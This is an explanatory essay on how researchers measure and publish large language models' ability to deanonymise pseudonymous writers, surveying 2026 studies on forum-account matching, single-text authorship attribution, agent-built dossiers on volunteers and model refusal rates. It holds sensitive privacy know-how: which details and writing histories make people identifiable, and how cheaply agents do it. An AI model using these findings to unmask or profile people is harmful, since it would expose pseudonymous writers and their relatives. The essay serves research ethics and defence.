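# Publishing evaluations of AI deanonymisation without releasing the attack procedure

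## Deanonymisation, capability tests and the problem of publishing them

Deanonymisation, also called re-identification, means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. Until recently it required either a well-organised database or a patient investigator. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work using ordinary writing, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it. The measurements matter to people who post under pseudonyms and to the companies and lawmakers who could protect them. But to measure this ability, researchers have to build a working attack, so a complete account of the test is also a set of instructions for unmasking someone.

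An invented example shows why unmasking is possible. A woman writes on a gardening forum under a made-up name. Over three years she mentions the harbour town of 60,000 people where she lives, her night shifts at the hospital, her beehives, and the twins who have just started school. No single post identifies her. But suppose one resident in 100 works nights at the hospital, which leaves 600 people. If one person in 200 keeps bees, about three of the 600 do, and it is unlikely that two of those three have twins of the same age. This calculation assumes the facts are unrelated, which is never quite true, but it shows roughly how quickly a few details narrow the search. A colleague who knows about the bees and the twins could then recognise her and read everything else she wrote, including the posts about her marriage.

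In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) state the general principle that a few facts about a person, none of them unique, can together identify that person. They trace the idea back about sixty years and note that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person from the world's population. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, and 33 halvings reduce eight billion people to one. In the example, the town's name alone supplies about 17 of the 33 bits.

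### Practical obscurity

Hardly anything the woman wrote was secret. Her neighbours know about the bees, and people at the hospital know about the shifts. She stayed anonymous because identifying her meant reading three years of posts, guessing which details mattered and checking them against people in the town. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, the protection people have when facts about them are public but take too much work to find and combine.

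The term "practical obscurity" became established through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A television correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal record summary, or "rap sheet", of a businessman named Charles Medico. They argued that a list of arrests and convictions could hardly invade anyone's privacy because these are public events, and an appeals court largely agreed. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, adopting the government's term and seeing "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. On this view, gathering public facts together can harm a person even if each fact was already open to inspection.

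Pseudonymous accounts had the same protection for the same reason. A skilled investigator could often unmask one, but the work took hours and was worthwhile only for a valuable target. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that language models have removed this barrier. They paid between one and four dollars for each profile their system investigated. On their account, the models need only pick up the same clues as a good investigator, for far less money. That extends the risk from people with rich and determined enemies, who never had much practical obscurity, to everyone else.

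### The Netflix ratings

The first large-scale attack of this kind used film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for better recommendation software and released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. The company had removed the names, and it told subscribers on its website that no identifying information remained.

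Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* that an outsider needs to know very little about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record. Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with slightly more accurate dates were enough. This is possible because almost everyone has rated a few films that few others have, and most subscribers' ratings did not closely match anyone else's in the dataset.

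Those percentages come from a simulation in which the attacker's outside knowledge was drawn from the Netflix records themselves. To show that an attacker could get such knowledge elsewhere, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database, where people review films publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they looked at only a few dozen reviewers. Their program compared each reviewer's public ratings with the anonymous records and declared a match only if one record fit much better than any other. Two reviewers produced very strong matches, while nearly all the others produced no comparable match.

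The two researchers had no ground truth, meaning known correct identities to check their guesses against, so they relied on how far each best-matching record stood out from the runner-up. They fairly called the result a proof of concept, since they had shown that the records were distinctive and could feasibly be linked to a public source, but not what share of reviewers an attacker could find this way. Even so, the two links exposed ratings their owners had never made public, and the researchers could guess at one user's political and religious views from the ratings. In March 2010 Netflix dropped its plans for a further contest and settled a lawsuit, according to headlines Narayanan collects in *De-anonymization*, a list of publications and press coverage.

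The Netflix study is also an early example of researchers withholding attack code. Lermen and colleagues list it among the works that did so, and explain that once a dataset is public, there is usually no defence left to deploy. The withholding was only partial. Narayanan and Shmatikov named neither reviewer, but they published their method in mathematical form, and a competent programmer could have rebuilt the attack from it.

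For years this kind of deanonymisation was limited because it needed structured tables of ratings or purchases, and most of what people leave online is prose. When Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix method to facts drawn from forum posts, it identified almost nobody, while their language models identified many people.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A deanonymisation evaluation might test, for example, whether a system can work out a person's real name from their posts on a discussion site. Researchers need a test set of people whose identities they already know, and an attack system made up of one or more AI models and the software around them. In outline, the attack system collects clues, looks for candidates and checks the most likely ones. The researchers then score its guesses against the known identities and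 report the results.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tested whether their system could match the accounts to the profiles again. Every part of this design affects the result. As they acknowledge, people who disclose their real names on a forum are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. The same system could therefore do worse on a different test set without being any less capable.

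Scoring needs more than one number, because a system can name someone or decline to, which is called an abstention. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the system correctly identifies.

In a hypothetical test, a system tries to identify the owners of 100 anonymous accounts, all of whom it could in principle find. It names a person for 50 accounts, gets 45 right, and abstains on the other 50. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 100, or 45%. If the researchers set it to guess more often, it names a person for 80 accounts and gets 60 right, so recall rises to 60% and precision falls to 75%. Which setting is better depends on the attacker's aim. A stalker with one target may be willing to check several wrong names by hand, but someone who wants to unmask a whole forum automatically needs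 high precision.

The example makes the system look better than it otherwise might, because every account had an owner it could find. If the test also included 900 accounts whose owners were not among the candidates, the cautious version of the system should abstain on all of them. If it wrongly named someone for just 2%, it would make 18 more false identifications, and precision would drop from 90% to about 66%, while recall would stay the same. Readers therefore need to know how many of the people in the test could have been found at all to interpret a precision figure.

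Wrong guesses point to real people who did not write the text. They also restore some of the work that automation removed, because somebody has to separate the true matches from the false. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports a re-identification test on search-engine records. As automation expanded, the effort per correct match fell from more than five hours to about three, but only 5.2% of the claims from the extended automated workflow were right. An attacker without the answer key would have faced about eighteen false names for every true one.

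A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a refusal test measures how often it turns down requests that the developer might want it to refuse. A model may decline to name an author it could identify, or it may agree and get the name wrong. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that models rarely refuse to say who wrote a text, so refusals are seldom the obstacle at present.

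Refusals can still make a system's ability hard to measure. When Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, they judged nine answers correct and two wrong, and classed the other 22 as "refusals or abstentions". The system may have been able to identify some of those 22 but refused to name them. The nine correct answers are best read as a lower bound on its ability, and a less certain one than usual, because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

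### The dilemma

Scientists normally expect experiments to be repeatable. To repeat a deanonymisation test, another group would want its artefacts: the instructions given to the models, the code, the tool settings and the processed data. Much of this is operational detail, meaning information that lets a reader carry out the attack, so publishing it may help a stalker identify a stranger.

Much research is dual use, meaning it can help both people who protect others and people who harm them. Deanonymisation tests are an awkward case because, unlike a set of hard mathematics problems, a working system built for the test can also be used for an attack. The accompanying test set may also be a file of real people with their clues already extracted. Lermen and colleagues described their web-searching system only at a high level and withheld their matching code and processed datasets. They wrote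 that releasing the code would "needlessly make it trivial" to try a similar attack on people who really are anonymous.

Computer security has long had a version of this argument, because open scrutiny helps honest researchers find faults but may also help attackers exploit them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) mathematically models how attackers and well-meaning researchers respond to openness, and proves that under realistic conditions systems whose workings are hidden suffer more successful attacks than open ones. This is a serious point against secrecy, but it applies only partly to deanonymisation. The case for openness in security depends on somebody being able to respond to the faults that scrutiny finds, and nobody can retract ten years of forum posts that strangers have already copied.

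How much harm a release does depends on its uplift, the extra ability it gives an attacker. If a plain question to a commercial chatbot is enough to name an author, there is hardly any procedure to hide. Releasing a system with several carefully tuned stages could give an attacker more uplift, because the tuning may have taken skilled people months. But when researchers withhold the procedure, readers cannot rerun the test and have to take its precision and recall largely on trust, even though those figures may shape laws and product decisions.

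### Who needs the results

People who post under pseudonyms need to know what kinds of writing put them at risk, how the risk grows as they post more, and whether any precaution helps. They also need to know the error rate, since a false match could attribute a stranger's words to them.

Platforms that host the posts need to know what kind of access to user data an attack depends on. Their operators can then decide whether to limit how fast outsiders download data, watch for automated collection or stop offering bulk copies. Organisations that plan to release interviews or records need similar information before they publish, because they cannot take a dataset back. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers test such data against AI systems before release.

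AI developers need to know which of their models can identify people, how often those models refuse, and what misuse looks like from the developer's side. Describing that misuse takes more detail than a public paper should contain, but researchers can share it with developers privately. Regulators need to know what an attack costs per person, how much skill it takes, and whether data that a company calls anonymous is still anonymous. In a 2019 retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that whoever holds the data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals.

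A non-operational summary, which gives an evaluation's purpose, design, results and limits but no operational detail, can answer most of these questions. A forum user, for example, doesn't need to see the code to act on the finding that long posting histories are easy to match. Other researchers need more detail, because they want to know whether the result is true and whether a defence they have devised would have stopped the attack. If a researcher suspects that a few real names were left in the test profiles and inflated the score, someone has to look at the profiles to find out.

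## What AI systems can do: results of the main studies

Of five studies from 2026, four measure how well AI systems identify people, and one counts how often they refuse to try. The headline percentages from those four are hard to compare because the researchers gave their systems different starting material: interview transcripts, years of forum posts, a single unsigned text, or a volunteer's name.

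### Finding a person from the details in their words

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews conducted by an AI system about how people use AI at work. The interviewees included 125 scientists. Anthropic had redacted some details, and Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, asked whether widely available language models with web search could still identify the research the scientists described.

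A model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. The system then searched for matching publications and graded its confidence in each match. It gave its top grade to matches for seven interviews, and Li compared the transcripts and publications by hand and accepted six. In the seventh case, the scientist's paper was probably still under review and not yet available, but the system found papers by mostly the same authors.

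Six matches are 25% of the 24 interviews but less than 5% of all 125. A matched publication also doesn't always identify the interviewee. Some of the six scientists had described a dissertation, which has a single author, so the match identified them outright. A paper with five authors leaves five possible speakers unless other details narrow the choice. Li had no list of the true identities, so he couldn't calculate a firm precision or recall. Some of the other 18 scientists may also have been identifiable.

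Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Consumer chatbots, which require no programming, worked similarly well.

Interviews with scientists are close to ideal for this kind of search. The AI interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and in several cases the answers to its follow-up questions contained the details that made the project recognisable. Few people work on any one narrow research problem, and those who do usually publish under their own names. The 1,000 interviews with the general workforce, which Li did not test, probably contain fewer details that can be searched for. The scientists had a good deal to lose if identified, since some had admitted to doubts about their technical skills and others had criticised colleagues. More of them may become identifiable as they publish papers that were unfinished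 when they were interviewed.

Lermen and colleagues had a higher success rate with forum histories. Their web-searching system correctly named 226 of the 338 Hacker News users, or 67%. It abstained 86 times and named the wrong person 25 times, which gives a precision of 90%. (The three counts add up to 337, so one user is unaccounted for.) The researchers put the precision between 86% and 93%, allowing for the size of the sample. The system cost $1 to $4 a profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, it found between 25% and 52% of its targets, with precision between 72% and 90%.

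The Hacker News users had not hidden their names. Institutions, interests and the names of people they knew were left in their edited profiles, on the reasoning that none of these identifies anyone on its own. A whistleblower would leave out most of these details. The 67% is best read as the risk to people who write freely about their lives and rely on a pseudonym to protect them.

### Matching accounts within a large pool

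A system that searches the web relies partly on a commercial search engine, so it is hard to tell how much the language model contributes to its success. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of test in a closed setting, where they gave the system a person's LinkedIn profile and had it look for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker or employer who knows the target and wants to read what they write under another name would face the same task.

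At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for the method adapted from the Netflix study. In a search for 1,000 people, the system would find 451 correct accounts and about five wrong ones, while the older method would find one correct account. The improvement came mainly from the models' ability to weigh evidence. The first search for similar profiles, used alone, found 4.4% of the accounts at the same precision. Having a model compare the leading candidates in detail raised this tenfold.

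The test assumes that everyone in it has an account in the pool. The researchers accept that their recall may be too high for real targets, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, because a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. That seems reasonable, but precision would still fall if the system made fewer correct guesses. If people who guard their identity were ten times harder to find, the system would get about 45 accounts right per 1,000 people and still get about five wrong, so precision would fall from 99% to about 90%.

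Success also depends heavily on what people write about. When Lermen and colleagues tried to link Reddit users across different film communities, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%, though the older method matched no one. Someone who discusses films in two communities may never mention a job or a town in either. Across all the matching tests, the highest recall at 90% precision was 68%.

### Recognising the author of a single text

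Desai and colleagues gave their models much less to work with. They showed each model one text and asked it to name the author, with no web access, tools or other writing samples. The model could rely only on what it had learned in training.

Their most important material was 15,136 peer reviews, the anonymous reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They came from 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had the records needed to score the guesses.

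Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 37.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 22.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in this test with downloadable weights, scored 5.4%. The scoring allowed for small differences such as an abbreviated first name. With exact matching, Fable scored 50.2%.

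The models had to give their best guess even when unsure, so these percentages, unlike those in the forum tests, do not measure precision at a chosen level of caution. As a result, Fable attributed most of the reviews it got wrong to another researcher. An attacker could be right more often by ignoring low-confidence guesses. On texts from public sources, Fable was right 87% of the time in the roughly one-quarter of answers where it expressed most confidence. It named the wrong person while reporting at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of all its answers.

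Having a list of possible authors also helps. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the model had the conference's public list of reviewers. Its accuracy could not have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

The researchers also tested texts published too recently to be in the models' training data. Fable named the reviewer of 78% of a small set of reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, at least one author of 46% of new papers on language technology, and the username behind 31% of Reddit comments. The Reddit figure ranged from 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology.

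Reddit usernames are often pseudonyms, so a model that correctly names the account behind an unsigned comment may not reveal the author's real name. But it links the comment to everything else the account has posted, which an attacker could then search for personal details. The test used comments from people's regular accounts, so it does not show how often a model would recognise someone who had opened a separate account for a sensitive subject and wrote differently there.

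Over five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable's overall accuracy stayed at about 30%, but it gave the same name all five times for only a third of the comments. It was right every time on 25% of all the comments and wrong every time on 63%. Most of the variation was between one wrong name and another.

### Why familiarity with the author matters

A language model learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. If one person wrote thousands of the posts or dozens of the papers in that collection, the model can learn to associate their name with certain subjects, arguments and turns of phrase. It may then recognise a new, unsigned text by that person, much as a regular reader might recognise a favourite columnist. A person whose writing hardly appears in that collection is safe from this kind of recognition, however distinctive their style, because the model has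 not learned to connect that style with a name.

Desai and colleagues tested this explanation by asking the models to rate how familiar people were, from zero to three, given only their names. Fable identified none of the reviews by people it rated zero and 76% of those by people it rated three. Its success rate was also higher for writers with more exposure by outside measures. It recognised 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but 2% of comments by users who had posted nothing there before. For fiction, it named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, compared with 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile.

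A model's own familiarity rating for an account predicted successful identification better than the account's posting activity did. In a random pair of one account that Opus 5.5 identified and one it missed, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time. Ranking the pair by recent posts is correct 78% of the time.

All of this evidence is correlational, and the researchers could not directly check the role of exposure in training data because AI companies don't publish that data. Instead, they counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in one large open text collection. This count correlated only modestly (0.31) with how often Fable recognised the reviewer. Exposure is still the most plausible explanation, but prolific writers also tend to be senior and to have well-known specialities, and either could make their texts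 easier to attribute.

Subject matter clearly helps the model identify authors. For each of 34 recent papers, the researchers asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on the paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given only five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the main text and asked who wrote it, it answered correctly for 76% of the papers. So an academic who disguises their style but keeps writing about the same narrow problem still reveals a lot about who they are.

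Rewriting a text with AI hides some people's authorship much better than others'. Desai and colleagues had a model reword texts to hide the author's style while preserving the content. Accuracy in identifying authors fell from about 41% to 15% on a separate set of private peer reviews, but Opus 5.5's accuracy on research papers fell only from 35% to 31%. For writers it knew very well, Opus correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories before rewriting and an average of 27 to 28 afterwards. Deleting old posts also does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

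A model can identify more of the accounts it knows little or nothing about when it reasons for longer. With much more reasoning before it answered, Fable's accuracy rose from 8% to 44% on Reddit accounts it knew only slightly, although the researchers had only 19 such accounts to test, and from zero to 8% on accounts it didn't know. Newer models also recognise more people. Fable identified 31% of the Reddit comments, while Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older, identified 17%.

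### Investigating a named person

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a person's name. The four researchers, three of whom had also worked on the forum study, built an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a long task by itself. They had it write dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources that anyone can query online. This is profiling more than deanonymisation, but the two overlap. The agent sometimes connected a volunteer to an anonymous account, and an attacker who has unmasked somebody could then use an agent to compile a dossier on them.

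The researchers report that the agent matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Antipov (2026) gives the figures in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab. Three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other personal matters. They could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They answered 55% correctly, taking about four hours and costing an average of $284 per case. The agent reached the same score for $16 and got 78% right for $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

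The 88 questions covered seven people. The first $16 spent on each person yielded about seven correct answers, and the next $54 yielded only about three more. The cost of each additional correct answer therefore rose from about $2 to nearly $19, still less than half the investigators' average of about $41.

Seven people is a small sample, and the rules favoured the agent because the investigators had to stay online and could not interview witnesses or visit places as they would in an ordinary case. The result is good evidence that AI does desk research more cheaply than professionals, but it does not show what a full investigation would have found.

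A larger group judged dossiers about themselves. Antipov reports about 140 volunteers, of whom 89 read the whole dossier and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Participants rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, estimates that those 30 hours would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates.

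People are good judges of whether statements about their own lives are true, but they are much less qualified to say how long an investigator would have needed. The 30-hour estimate is therefore weaker evidence than the timed comparison. More than a third of the volunteers also did not complete the questionnaire, and their opinions might have differed.

About 80% of participants came across at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find, and 27% thought disclosure could do serious harm. Paleka and colleagues describe a man whose dossier showed that two of his relationships had overlapped, an infidelity he had believed "well hidden". Another participant's dossier gave a home address that, as far as the participant knew, was not on any website. The agent inferred these facts from separate pieces of information, so hiding one's name would not have prevented either discovery.

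Nearly 97% of participants found at least one mistake in the dossiers, according to Antipov, but in a closer check of 20 dossiers, only about 3% of claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. Both findings can hold because the dossiers are so long. At that rate, a dossier with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones.

Some errors were harmless, as when the agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for a volunteer's sister. Another volunteer's dossier wrongly suggested that they had exaggerated their achievements. 爱范儿 reports that participants or assessors considered 13% of the false statements capable of causing serious harm. The volunteers could spot such errors because they knew the truth, but an employer or a jealous partner would have no obvious way to tell a false accusation from the hundreds of correct details around it.

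### What models can do and what they agree to do

In the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of documents. In Xu's refusal test, published in December 2026, the models refused about half of direct requests to deanonymise someone. The tasks differed, and asking who wrote a text may look more innocent than explicitly asking to unmask a person.

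Refusal also depends on the product through which someone uses a model. Desai and colleagues received no answer from Fable 5.2 for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (about 26%) through one product, but for only 14 (about 1%) through another. The model was the same, so its ability to recognise authors presumably was too. A developer that quotes a single refusal rate may therefore be describing only one of the ways people use the model.

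When a model names nobody, it can be hard to tell why. Fable named nobody for 6.9% of documents, a figure that combines refusals, responses that Anthropic's systems blocked, and replies that analysed the text but concluded that the author was "anonymous". Most of these cases were closer to abstention than to refusal. Most of the "anonymous" replies cited a lack of evidence, and only 50 of 162 written refusals and "anonymous" replies mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

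Scores depend on how researchers count refusals and abstentions. Desai and colleagues calculated accuracy only over the texts that a model answered, so refusals did not lower it. In the forum test by Lermen and colleagues, every abstention reduced recall. If a developer made its model refuse more often, accuracy might stay the same while recall fell, even though the model's underlying ability had not changed. Low recall is therefore weak evidence of safety unless researchers also report how often the system refused.

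爱范儿 reports that 42% of the people Paleka and colleagues profiled said in the final questionnaire that AI assistants should usually decline to profile individuals, while 14% said assistants should usually help.

### Cost, and the people who remain hard to identify

Together, the studies strongly suggest that identifying someone has become cheap. Li's attempts cost cents, those of Lermen and colleagues cost a few dollars, and the full dossiers cost about $100. A single question to a model can cost even less. In a related task, Desai and colleagues spent $27 to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 1,000 documents.

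The comparison with human labour rests on less evidence. Only Paleka and colleagues paid professionals to attempt the same task as the machine; the other papers' figures for hours saved are estimates. But the gap is so wide that the exact ratio hardly matters. At one to four dollars each, an attacker could try 10,000 forum accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. Paying an investigator $72 an hour to spend one hour on each would cost $720,000. These sums exclude the work of building the system, which an attacker would have to do once, and of checking its answers, which grows with the number of targets.

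Who remains hard to identify depends on the method. Recognition from a single text fails for people who have published little, and it works less well on short texts. Fable identified the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Searching and matching fail when a person reveals few facts, as in the film communities, or when those facts don't appear in anything public under the person's real name.

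Being obscure protects a writer only against being identified by style. The night-shift worker with the beehives and the twins has probably written too little for a model to identify her that way. But a system that searches for facts might still find her if her local beekeeping club lists its members and the hospital names its staff. If a famous novelist publishes an unsigned story that reveals nothing personal, a model might recognise the style, but a search for facts would probably fail.

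Planting false information may do little to prevent deanonymisation. 爱范儿 describes a trial in which one volunteer planted small, reversible falsehoods online, including a wrong birth year and an invented girlfriend. The agent wrote in its dossier that the target appeared to be practising deliberate mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's spending by 5%. Because the trial had a single volunteer, it doesn't show how often such decoys fail.

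The figures are least certain for people who work hard to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues chose, for ethical reasons, not to run their system on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. The interviews are the closest substitute because the speakers' names really were missing, and fewer attempts to identify people succeeded there.

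## Building a test without unmasking strangers

To score a system's guesses, researchers need to know who the anonymous people are. Those with the most to lose from being identified, such as whistleblowers or people hiding from violent partners, keep their identities secret, and a researcher who uncovered them would be doing the harm that researchers want to warn about. Inviting these people to take part hardly helps, because anyone who accepts has to tell the researcher who they are.

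A study's findings are hard to interpret without ground truth. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the earlier work on Anthropic's interviews to all 1,250 transcripts and accepted 43 matches after several rounds of checking. Like Li, they had no list of identities to check the matches against. They told Anthropic about the results but did not publish the names. Publishing them could have exposed participants or, if a match was wrong, implicated someone who had nothing to do with the interview.

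Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, came closer to unmasking strangers. With an ethics board's approval, they had an AI system infer personal details about 250 real Reddit users from their posts. They then compared the ten most identifiable users with public professional profiles. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and only one candidate for one user. Other inferred details also fitted that candidate, but only the user could have confirmed the match, and the researchers had no contact with users. They chose not to automate the comparison with profiles, partly for ethical reasons and partly because they could not evaluate it properly.

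Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferred details and counted a detail as correct only if both agreed. This shows that human readers would draw much the same conclusions as the system. But if a user had lied about their age, the system and both researchers could all have been wrong.

Researchers therefore use people whose identity somebody already knows, or invented people. The five main ways to do this each affect the result differently.

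### Public profiles with the links removed

Some people publicly link a forum account to their real name. Researchers can remove the link and test whether a system can recover it, as Lermen and colleagues did with Hacker News users.

The direct harm is small, since a correct guess reveals only what the person has already published. But the edited profiles are still a file on real people, who may change their minds and delete the link from their own pages. They cannot delete it from a dataset that others have downloaded. Re-identification methods also keep improving, and *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing under European data protection guidelines, notes that reassessing the risk later cannot correct such a release.

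This method probably overstates recall for careful users. In the larger Hacker News test, only 995 of about 89,000 active accounts had a usable link. Someone who puts their name on their profile has little reason to leave their employer, their city or an old project out of their comments. Researchers can delete the name, but years of unguarded posts remain. These users also have a professional page under their real name that repeats many of the same facts, which the system can match to their comments. A careful user may have no such page, or may have avoided mentioning its contents on the forum.

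In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched film fans across Reddit communities and found that users who disclosed more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, their system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, compared with 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who mention more films probably also write more in general, which could account for some of this fifteenfold difference.

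Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed more sensitive matters tended to reveal fewer identifying details, which would mean that the people who most need anonymity are harder to identify than the average user. The scoring method weakens this finding. The researchers averaged each of two scores across a user's details, and the details they classed as sensitive were by definition hard to link to a person, so a user with many details of one kind would tend to score low on the other scale.

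Even among openly identified users, some are much easier to find than others. On Reddit, the web-searching system found academics about twice as often as people discussing their careers, who mostly wrote about general software topics. One recall figure therefore cannot represent everyone on a platform.

Deleting links can also make the test too hard. Careful people sometimes slip and post a personal address or a link to their own website, and the editing removes these mistakes. This added difficulty probably offsets only a little of the advantage the system gets from being tested on people who were never hiding.

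### One person's history split in two

Researchers can also split one account's posts into two sets and test whether a system recognises that the same person wrote both. They know the right answer without knowing anybody's name, and they can do this for thousands of people.

Lermen and colleagues split Reddit histories by community in the film test and by date in another test. In the second, they discarded a year of comments between the two halves so the system could not match them just because both mentioned the same election or house move. They created 5,000 pairs this way and added the later halves of 5,000 other users' histories as wrong answers. They also included 5,000 earlier halves with no matching later half, to test whether the system would wrongly find a match.

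A correct answer in this test links an account only to itself, so the test is less intrusive than others that use real people's writing. But the users have not agreed to take part. To compare the two halves of an account, the system condenses hundreds of comments into a short description that may include someone's town, job and illness. A file of such descriptions would be a convenient list of targets, and the researchers did not release theirs.

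Unlike the edited profiles, split histories can include people who have never revealed their names. But both halves come from someone who was not trying to look like two people. If the woman with the beehives opened a second account to write about an illness, she would probably not mention the bees or the twins, but both halves of her split gardening posts would mention them.

The rules for choosing users also make the task easier. The split by date required at least three years of activity and 100 comments on each side of the gap. The film test kept only people who had mentioned at least one of the same films in both sets, since no method could match the others from films alone. Recall in these tests therefore describes active users with something to match. It also measures only whether accounts were linked, which may not reveal a name.

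### Volunteers

Volunteers can agree to the test, confirm whether an answer is right and withdraw. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with the files on personal computers, offers a model for protecting volunteers. Contributors could withdraw their files at any time, which also removed the files from any profile based on them. They inspected and approved the processed material before use. The researchers replaced private content with material about fictional people or recreated it without identifiers. A deanonymisation test can copy the consent and withdrawal rules, but replacing the identities would leave the system with no real person to find.

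Volunteers are often few and similar to the researchers. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 398 private peer reviews from four members of their own team and two doctoral students. Of these, 132 were short summary reports by only two people. The model named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews and 31% of the summaries, or about 56% overall. With a different mix of texts from the same six people, that figure could have been well above 60% or below 40%. People in hiding are also unlikely to volunteer, so a larger group would not necessarily represent them.

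Testing people on their own writing can also leak the answer to the model. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, an AI product quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. The software had access to the user's details, so the model did not need to recognise the style. The team then ran its tests in a way that hid these details from the model, except in a few cases where the team judged that the details would not matter.

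Small groups are hard to describe without identifying their members. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember earlier conversations, did not report the demographics of the eight volunteers in its pilot because these could have identified individuals. This protects the volunteers, but readers cannot judge how typical they are.

### Relatives and partners who never agreed

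Volunteers can consent only for themselves. In the dossier study by Paleka and colleagues, the man with two overlapping relationships had agreed to the investigation, but presumably neither of his partners had. The study included questions about volunteers' families and relationships, so the agent was bound to collect facts about other people. If each of the roughly 140 dossiers covered ten relatives, partners and friends, the study would have gathered information on about 1,400 people who had not consented.

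*Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI imitation of its lead author, built with that person's own message archive. The archive involved 2,949 friends, colleagues and partners who had not explicitly consented, and some of the close friends whose confidences it contained had died. A web search would turn up far fewer people, but it would still involve many acquaintances when only one person had consented.

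*Who are you?* removed other people's names and notes that this can limit a system's ability to recall useful information. Removing names would also offer little protection in a dossier. If the dossier names the volunteer and describes "a sister" with a drinking problem, anyone who knows the family will know who she is.

Researchers can ask everyone for consent in a small, closed group. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of an AI agent in group chats, obtained recorded consent from every person whose messages it used. Even so, one of the researchers keeps the chats on a private device, because they contain health information, family matters and pictures of children that no reasonable anonymisation would make safe to publish. Getting everyone's consent would be harder in a dossier study, because the researchers do not know who will appear in a dossier until the agent has written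 it, and asking a former partner for permission could cause trouble for the volunteer.

Letting volunteers read their dossiers can also expose other people's private information. A brother might learn from his own dossier about a debt or divorce his sister had kept from him. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking only about the volunteer, deleting passages about others before anyone reads them, and destroying the dossier after scoring. But each step limits what the study can measure. For instance, an agent that finds targets through their relatives may look weaker if it isn't allowed to look at relatives.

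### Closed archives

Some organisations hold both anonymous texts and their authors' names, as the organisers of the ICML 2020 conference did. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the conference's former program co-chair, Hal Daumé III, ran all the experiments on its reviews. The other researchers never received the reviews, and the team published only aggregate results.

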